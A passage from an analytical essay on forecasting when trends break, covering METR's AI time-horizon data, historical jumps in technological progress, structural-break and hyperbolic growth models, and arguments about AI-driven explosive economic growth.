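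Alexander's third case is about AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assembled 228 software tasks and timed professional engineers on most of them. A model's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time, which is about four minutes for GPT-4. In METR's original data, published in March 2025, the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

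*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the new fit implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their level of June 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest horizon in March 2025 at about an hour. If it was one to two hours by June, the ceiling was two to four hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is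 inexact because the tasks differ, but the best models reached roughly 7 to 14 times the ceiling.

The choice of scale for the fit explains part of the error. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Under their method, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% counts 36 times as much as missing a two-minute horizon by a factor of two, so the last few models determine almost the whole curve. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, since METR's curve was fitted to minimise a different error and all the errors were measured on the data used for fitting.

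Early sigmoids look almost exactly like exponentials, so a logarithmic scale would not have solved the problem. A logistic curve, the usual sigmoid, is only 10% below its initial exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at its inflection point. Measurements of time horizons are often less precise than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is less than half the estimate, so that measurement alone could not show whether the curve had passed its inflection point.

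Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate curve, which treats an AI model's capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The first sigmoid had its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. The November data contradict that flattening.

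The theory behind this model is more convincing than the dates it predicts. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is a product of evenly spaced sigmoids, it grows exponentially at first, slows as successive components mature, and flattens after the last one does. Further growth requires new components, and their arrival can't be predicted from data on the existing ones. Ge and colleagues present their curves as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

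Extending the trend worked much better. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run pace implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too low, but in November Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her median.

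### Trends can also end upwards

The time-horizon trend did break, but growth sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's updated doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% range 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The ranges don't overlap. Yearly growth rose from about 3.6-fold to 6.9-fold, and the latest doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to about tenfold. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train.

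T/(T + t) does not predict the direction of a break. A forecaster who expected the earlier trend to end in 2023 would have been right, but could still have predicted the wrong direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that growth had already reached tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

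The acceleration does not seem to result from how METR estimates task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

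There is a separate dispute about whether practical usefulness has grown as fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 and 41 times the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. A benchmark trend can continue while a related trend that matters more to planners slows down.

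### Trends that did end

Alexander chose his examples of people wrongly predicting that a trend would flatten because they were embarrassing, and nobody makes a list of the correct predictions. His examples show that such forecasts can fail badly, but not how often they fail.

He gives airspeed records as a counterexample. They rose for about seventy years as engineers moved from propellers to jets and then to engines that work partly as ramjets. They stopped at around 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. Under the age rule, a seventy-year-old trend has a 99% chance of lasting another year. In a less dramatic case, Spain's economic output grew by more than 3% a year for over a decade, then fell after the financial crisis and took about ten years to recover. A forecast that extended growth of 3.5% a year for those ten years would have been about 40% too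 high.

Some forecasters favor a weak prior towards an early slowdown, even though nobody can reliably predict the date, because any exponential reaches a physical or economic ceiling within a modest number of doublings. Others reply that people who study the known drivers of a trend tend to overlook the new ones that replace them, as jets replaced propellers. The age rule is compatible with a weak prior towards an early end, since it always makes the next year the most likely one for a trend to end. For a seven-year-old trend, the probability is 12.5% for the next year and 9.7% for the year after. A 12.5% chance is far too low to justify forecasting no growth next year.

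A trend can also end without producing an extreme deviation. A series that grows 2.5-fold a year would need 2.5 years without growth to fall a factor of ten below trend. For it to be that far below trend after four years, growth would have to stop completely within the first year and a half. The age rule gives a 33% chance that a three-year-old trend ends that soon, 18% for a seven-year-old one and 9% for a 16-year-old one. These figures are upper limits on the chance of such a stop, because they also count trends that end in an acceleration or a milder slowdown. If growth fell to 1.6-fold a year, for example, the series would be at most about a factor of six below trend after four years.

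## How often technologies jump ahead of trend

A series can also jump ahead of its trend in a single step, when one new product or discovery beats everything before it by a wide margin. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts such jumps in fields from shipbuilding to superconductors. The researchers wanted a baseline for judging whether AI might advance that way.

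### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old pace arrived at once. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress at that pace. Subtracting the five years that passed makes the jump 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses percentage growth instead. At 2% a year, for example, a doubling counts as 35 years of progress.

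A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and a longer one as large. AI Impacts also calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, all at once, and five more brought 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for this to be remarkable.

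The table shows six of the ten large jumps, with the approximate ratio of the new record to the old one:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | New record divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | 1.9 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 3 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | 4 |
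| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship tonnage | 416 | 6 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 | 2,250 |

Only two of the six exceeded the old record by a factor of ten or more. The others count as centuries of progress because the earlier trends were so slow.

*Historic trends in bridge span length*, by AI Impacts, reports a 132-year jump for the George Washington Bridge, assuming linear growth like the calculation in the first section. With constant percentage growth between 1826 and 1929 instead, the jump is 54 years and no longer counts as large.

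The American Society of Civil Engineers' profile *George Washington Bridge* credits the chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, with a more flexible design that saved nearly $10 million. The location also helped, since a crossing between New York City and New Jersey was unusually valuable. Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* dates the design, with its span of about 3,500 feet, to 1924. Someone who knew the plans could have forecast, seven years ahead, a jump that extrapolating from earlier record spans would have missed.

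The first transatlantic flights were a jump in crossing speed because aircraft were already far faster than any passenger liner by the time they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles. Liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when Alcock and Brown flew across in a modified bomber in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range to cross the ocean.

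Missiles had to pass a similar threshold. A ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted this.

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it investigated, and the average rate of such jumps was 0.1% per trend per year. The researchers went looking for jumps, so these figures are not a base rate for trends in general. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then investigated the promising cases for which they could find data. AI Impacts calls the results a loose upper bound. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of about 0.02% a year, but that includes thousands of early years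 with poor data.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had described jumps of more than about ten years as rare on measures that people care about. After the larger investigation, Grace came to think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

### A sample chosen without jumps in mind

Nuño Sempere, who had also studied the Great Eastern, warned in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that he had heard of the ship because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence about base rates. He suggested working through a general list of technologies instead.

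He later did this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the jumps big, including those in aviation, printing and radar, which means 24% of the technologies had a big jump. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass a test as strict as AI Impacts'. That leaves four of 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to roughly 10%.

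Sempere turned this into a yearly rate by counting the years from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, leaving out printing, which jumped in 1450. He therefore assumed a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that have a jump at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology is one of them gives 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about.

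That probably overstates the rate, because the 88 years leave out the time after each jump and the technologies that never had one. If the 50 technologies average 200 years of history since 1750, four jumps in 10,000 technology-years is a rate of 0.04% a year. The match with AI Impacts' 0.1% is therefore partly a coincidence.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30%, and the yearly chance to 2% if such a jump ever happens. Together, these imply a chance of about 0.6% in the first year and 2.3% over four years. He said he drew on his experience as a forecaster and did not make the adjustment "in a principled way".

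Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, replied that the two projects measured different stages of the same selection process. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts' 32% is the share of such candidates that have a large, robust one. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, which matches Sempere's four in 50.

The projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. Korzekwa left out one doubtful case and got a share of about 42%, somewhat above 32%. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish 42% from 32%. If the true share were 32%, finding two jumps would be about as likely as finding three.

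Korzekwa's more serious objection was that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. "Robotics", for example, contains many more technologies than "condoms". A broad category will often include a jump somewhere, even if jumps in any single technology are rare. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrower categories. Big jumps were about equally common in both, at 5 of 21 and 7 of 29, although medium-sized ones were more common in the broad categories. With so few cases, the check could easily have missed a real difference.

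The coding was also subjective. Sempere acknowledged that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many. Critics disputed several of the 12, including the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. It was slower and less reliable than its rival at first, and the cost of computation kept falling at nearly the same pace when it was invented in 1959. But Sempere thought AI Impacts' test was too strict because it excluded real jumps that were poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press.

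### The assumed curve changes the count

Even with good data, the number of jumps depends on the curve the researcher expects the data to follow. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) examines the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. If the expected trend is linear at first and then exponential, tonnage has 11 jumps of more than ten years and weight has six. The largest jump came with HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled ship of 1860 that was 77 years ahead of the tonnage trend.

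The data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants that AI Impacts fitted to the data. With this curve, neither tonnage nor weight has a jump of more than ten years, and Warrior is only nine years early. This is partly built into the formula. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship can be more years ahead of it than remain until then. The real ships, of course, did not become infinitely large, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. A curve that removes every jump from the past can still give absurd forecasts. (A later section covers hyperbolic growth models.)

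Measuring errors as multiples avoids much of this problem over short horizons. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. If both curves start from the naval record of 1852, the ship was about 6.0 times as large as the exponential forecast for 1858 (a log error of 0.78 OOM) and about 5.3 times as large as the hyperbolic one (0.72 OOM).

Sempere found the same sensitivity in the time it takes to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved per year, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in percentage reductions. Only the 27.5-year lead would count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard.

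Forecasters had a related dispute over GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest language model announced four months earlier. One forecaster estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Critics replied that nobody had used the perplexity trend to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, such as learning a task from a few examples, and that these abilities mattered more than the score.

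GPT-3 was not a ten-year jump by either measure. The largest language models grew about fifty-fold between 2018 and early 2020, so another factor of ten represented well under two years of progress. The argument over GPT-3's abilities was harder to settle because nobody had a trend line for them.

### From products to totals

Most of AI Impacts' jumps were in the features of individual products:

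| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years, per trend | Jumps of over a century, per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else, including totals for industries and societies | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

All the jumps in the last group came from a single trend. Their number matches the number of jumps that AI Impacts found in European book production, for which it had data only every 50 or 100 years. Grace is not surprised that such a noisy series was sometimes a century ahead of its best-guess curve. The total capacity of transatlantic cables, which is much better documented, had no jump of more than ten years between 1956 and 2018.

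One product can break a record without much affecting a total. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably a moderate jump in the amount of cotton one worker could clean, but US cotton production was already growing very fast and continued on the same path.

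A better AI chip would also raise total computing power gradually. Suppose a new chip delivers ten times as much computing power per dollar. If buyers spend 10% of their budgets on it in the first year, total new compute is 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been. If they spend half, it is 5.5 times as high. The total rises tenfold only when the new chip has replaced all the others, which requires factories to make enough of the new chips.

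Spending on a single project can jump much further than total spending. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant compared a hypothetical secret AI project costing $1 trillion with the largest known projects of the time, which cost about $100 million. The secret project would have cost 10,000 times as much but been less than four years ahead of trend, because AI developers were increasing their use of computing power so quickly. Total spending has less room to jump because it is limited by the combined budgets of all buyers and the time it takes to build data centres.

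The same arithmetic makes AI Impacts' threshold unsuitable for new compute. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold jump equals only 2.5 years of progress, so it would not count. To be ten years ahead of trend, new compute would have to be about 9,500 times the forecast. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a tenfold miss. It is even weaker evidence about sudden falls, because most of AI Impacts' trends follow record values, which can't go down.

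Changes in the growth rate may be more relevant to totals than jumps are. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of the 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. One example is the record temperature for superconductivity, which rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the ceramic superconductor of 1987, compared with 0.41 before. A total might respond late to a new technology because, according to Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), the first version is usually of little practical use but later versions improve quickly.

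Around the time of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, so a forecast at the old pace would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 after a century. In a fast-growing series, a similar error builds up in only a few years. If a new kind of chip raised the growth of new compute from 2.5-fold to fourfold a year, the total would be 6.6 times the forecast after four years, even without a jump in any single year.

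## Models in which the growth regime changes

If a series' growth rate has changed before, a forecaster can use that history to estimate how often the rate changes and by how much. The models in this section let the rate change rarely but by a lot, unlike the drifting growth rates in an earlier section, which change a little every year.

### Drawing future breaks from past ones

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, turn past breaks into a forecast in five steps:

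1. Split the record into regimes by estimating the break dates, and estimate each regime's parameters, such as its growth rate and noise.
2. Treat these parameters as draws from one common distribution, and estimate its centre and spread.
3. Use the lengths of past regimes to estimate the probability that a regime survives each further period.
4. Work out the forecast for each possible future, with no break, one break or several. Each new regime takes its parameters from the common distribution.
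5. Average these forecasts by their probabilities, then do the same across different assumptions about how many breaks the past contained.

As a simplified example, take a 16-year record with three regimes, in which a series grew 1.6-fold, then fourfold, then 2.5-fold a year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 a year, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Two breaks in 16 years suggest a 12.5% chance of a break each year. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM a year, and allow at most one new regime in the next four years:

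| Start of the new regime | Probability | Standard deviation of the log error after four years | Chance of a tenfold miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.30 OOM | 0.1% |
| Year 1 | 12.5% | 0.85 OOM | 24% |
| Year 2 | 10.9% | 0.67 OOM | 14% |
| Year 3 | 9.6% | 0.50 OOM | 5% |
| Year 4 | 8.4% | 0.36 OOM | 0.6% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives a 5% chance of a tenfold miss in either direction, compared with about one in 1,150 if the growth rate can't change. Nearly all of this comes from breaks in the first two years, because later breaks leave too little time for a large gap to grow.

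Even 5% is too low, because the spread of growth rates is estimated from three regimes and the normal distribution doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. Using the Student's t distribution for three observations instead raises the chance to about 11%.

Pesaran and colleagues tested their method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. Monthly data from 1947 to 1997 supported six breaks, and they forecast the next 60 months. Their forecasts had a root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, of 1.36 percentage points. Three standard methods that ignore future breaks had errors of 2.00 to 2.06 points. Rates fell sharply after 2000, and about two thirds of the actual rates in 2001 and 2002 were in the top or bottom 5% of the forecast that ruled out new breaks. None were in the top or bottom 5% of the forecast that allowed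 for them.

The advantage is clear, but all the forecasts started from the same month, and the five years that followed probably included a break. It would be smaller in a calmer period.

A new regime is much more likely to last five years if the model allows some regimes to be more stable than others. On average, a regime had a 97.2% chance of surviving each month. If every regime had that same chance, a new one would have an 18% chance of lasting five years. With the estimated variation between regimes, the chance is about 39%, because the most stable regimes can last for a very long time.

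### Hanson's growth modes

When a model draws all its regimes from one distribution estimated from a short series, most of them resemble regimes the series has already had. To find examples of larger changes, some researchers have studied the output of the whole human economy.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few exponential trends, called modes. Each new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the previous one until it dominates the total. Hanson used a data series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built mainly from population estimates, but replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates.

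Hanson combines an old mode x and a new mode y with this formula:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If a is 1, total output is just the sum of the two. A larger a makes the transition more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. His preferred fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
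| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 |

The factor for hunting is relative to the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Industry starts to dominate so late because a is only 0.094 for the transition to industry, which spreads that transition over centuries.

Hanson then assumes that the next speed-up will be similar to the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three factors gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The timing is less clear. If output grew by the same factor in the industry mode as it did in the farming or hunting mode, the next mode would already have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

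The three doubling times agree closely, but they come from three observations, one of which is about brains, not economies. If only the two transitions between human economies are used, a 95% prediction range based on Student's t distribution runs from no acceleration to a doubling time of about an hour and a half.

The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It has an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, followed by an industrial mode with a doubling time of 15 years. Repeating the inference with these modes gives a doubling time for the next mode of between 18 days and four years. The economy would grow by 19% a year with a four-year doubling time and about a millionfold a year with an 18-day one. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to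 four years, while the abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days.

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold. The result is encouraging for the sum of exponentials, but the industrial mode was already under way by 1900, so the test shows little about whether the method can predict a mode that hasn't started.

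Hanson's preferred fit implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. De Long's series includes a rough allowance for new and better products, which standard figures leave out, but this difference explains less than half of the gap.

If Hanson is right, planners would get almost no warning of a new growth mode from economic totals. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. Within six more years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it did over the previous two million years.

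### Roodman's single equation

A sudden take-off can happen without a new process beginning. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018), people keep combining and modifying existing goods to make new ones, and this same process produces an industrial revolution.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also uses one process for all of history. In words, the growth rate of world output depends on the size of the economy, a constant rate of depreciation and random shocks. In symbols:

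dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with s represents output that people reinvest in growth, and δ is depreciation, which is negative. The last term adds a random shock dW at every instant, scaled by σ. Roodman chose this term's form partly because it gives the equation an exact solution.

The exponent B determines how the size of the economy affects its growth rate. When B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, whereas B = 0 gives exponential growth apart from the shocks. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without depreciation and shocks, each doubling of output would then take about 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7 years, 9.3 years and so on. All the doublings together take 63 years, so output becomes infinite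 at the end of that period.

The data run from 10,000 BC, when Roodman puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. It gives a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite.

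That probability assumes the equation is exactly right, and Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) treats the result as a sign that economic growth is unstable and could speed up dramatically or collapse. In a related simulation where growth uses up natural resources, output rises rapidly and then crashes.

The fitted curve is far above ordinary forecasts long before 2047. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037, compared with about $115 trillion if output grows by 2.5% a year from 2019.

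Forecasts from similar curves have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Hanson's best fit of this kind to world output reached infinity in 2004.

Roodman also tested whether his model could have anticipated the industrial revolution. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, and actual output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the chance of any three given results in a row all being that high would be one in a thousand. The four results since 1990 were all at low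 percentiles.

Slow recent growth makes the projected date much later. If output would become infinite in 28 years and B is 0.55, output should be growing by about 6.5% a year. Between 2000 and 2019, it grew by an average of 3.7%. Starting from that pace and keeping the same B moves the explosion to the late 2060s.

### Growth by constant amounts

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether even steady exponential growth is the right baseline. It studies total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year in the additive model, and by a roughly constant percentage in the exponential model. Both models allow the yearly increase to drift.

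In the United States, productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1% after 60 years, when productivity was 2.5 times as high. Under the additive model, the productivity slowdown that economists have long puzzled over in this period did not happen.

Jones and colleagues compared the models by making ten-year forecasts from every year of the US record, using only the productivity data available by that year. Each forecast assigns a probability density to every possible outcome, and the model's score is the logarithm of the density at the actual outcome. The difference between the models' total scores measures how strongly the evidence supports one over the other.

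A lead of 3 would normally multiply the odds in a model's favour by 20. Jones and colleagues consider this too strong when neither model is exactly right, so they divide the lead by four, which means a lead of 3 only doubles the odds. They start with a 90% probability for the exponential model. The probability of the additive model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s.

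The pattern also appears outside the United States. The additive model did better in most of 23 countries, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose in nearly a straight line for long periods, even during their economic miracles. The evidence for China is ambiguous because its growth changed abruptly around 1980.

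The additive model also has breaks, where the size of the yearly increase changes. The yearly increase in US productivity rose from about 0.02 early in the record to 0.07 by 1950, in units of the 1890 level. Neither model could predict this change, which began around 1930, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were too low. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds earlier upward breaks around 1650 and 1830. A forecaster who uses the additive model therefore still has to estimate the probability of another break from these three.

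For short forecasts, the choice between the models hardly matters. If productivity is growing by 1% a year now, it will be 10.5% higher in ten years under the exponential model and 10% higher under the additive one. After a century, it will be 2.7 times its present level under the exponential model and twice that level under the additive one. After two centuries, the multiples are 7.3 and 3.

None of this directly refutes Roodman, because he models total output, which includes the effects of population growth. Jones and colleagues also didn't test an accelerating model, and they acknowledge they can't reject models that curve upwards more weakly than the exponential. But their results agree with his about recent decades, in which growth was slower than an accelerating model predicts. Their data end in 2022, too early to show any effect of the latest AI models.

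### The argument that AI will start a new regime

For most of history, a larger economy could support more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still. This loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI can do the work of researchers and engineers, the economy could again turn its output into more workers, this time by building chips and power plants.

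Roodman illustrates the loop with an economy that has one unit of each input, such as labour and capital, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the inputs doubles output. If research also doubles the level of technology, output quadruples to 4. Reinvesting four times as much then triples both the inputs and technology, so output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stayed fixed, growth wouldn't accelerate.

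Tom Davidson examined this argument in a 2021 report on explosive growth, which he defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in 2023. They found it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. AI can do nearly all the work that production and research now need people for.
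2. The economy can add AI workers much faster than it can add people.
3. New ideas don't become harder to find so quickly that the extra research achieves little.
4. No essential input stays scarce, and governments don't stop the expansion.

Experts disagree widely about the first premise. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but changes in a question's wording alone can shift such forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

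**Diminishing returns.** Roodman's equations show how hard ideas can be to find before the loop stops accelerating. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when every input that the economy can expand through reinvestment grows by 1%. Let φ describe how past discoveries affect new research, with negative values meaning that each discovery makes the next one harder. If technology affects only research in this way, growth tends to accelerate when

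φ > −β / (1 − β)

Using US data for 1930–2015, Roodman estimates φ at about −3. If machines are the only expandable input and β is 0.3, growth accelerates only if φ is above −0.43, so it doesn't accelerate at Roodman's estimate. If AI can also replace most human labour and β is 0.9, φ only has to be above −9, and growth does accelerate. With φ at −3, growth accelerates only if β is above 0.75. Partial automation might therefore raise growth for a while without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

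The estimate of φ is uncertain. Roodman's data since 10,000 BC imply a value of about 0.2, which would make acceleration much easier. The recent estimate is a safer guide to modern research, because with a positive φ, growth should have accelerated over the last century even with human labour fixed, and it didn't.

Jones and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. Measured research effort has risen greatly since the 1930s, while the yearly increase in US productivity has stayed about the same. Supporters of the AI argument can reply that research spending captures only part of innovation, and that AI could expand the research workforce by far more than in the past. This is reasonable but requires extrapolating well beyond the data.

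**Bottlenecks.** Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project and people must do the other 10%. If the AI worked ten times as fast as people, the project would be 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast. The formula with β understates this problem because it allows plenty of one input to make up for a shortage of another.

Supporters reply that AI developers would have a strong incentive to automate the remaining tasks next, since those tasks would be limiting overall progress. A tenfold speed-up of research would also be a large change in itself. But growth keeps accelerating only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking.

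**Scarce inputs.** In Roodman's equations, reinvestment raises production immediately, but chip factories and power plants take years to build. He points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that such delays prevent infinite growth, though output could still become enormous. Limits on energy and materials also cap the economy's eventual size, but they don't rule out very fast growth before it reaches that cap. For a forecast only a few years ahead, construction times may matter more than any ultimate limit.

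The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for the first premise, at least in software. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its latest pace, it will rise from 27 hours (about three and a half working days) to two working weeks in about six months. But the horizon is based on succeeding at test tasks half the time, which is easier than completing real projects. It is harder to judge from outside how much of their own research AI companies have automated, and Sarma and colleagues want the companies to monitor this in a standard way.

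A self-reinforcing expansion should eventually appear in the totals, but it hasn't so far. New compute has kept growing 2.5-fold a year even as time horizons grew faster. One would expect this if AI were speeding up software research while factories and power supplies limited how fast hardware could grow, but also if AI weren't yet contributing much to the growth of compute.

### Two transitions and a reconstructed past

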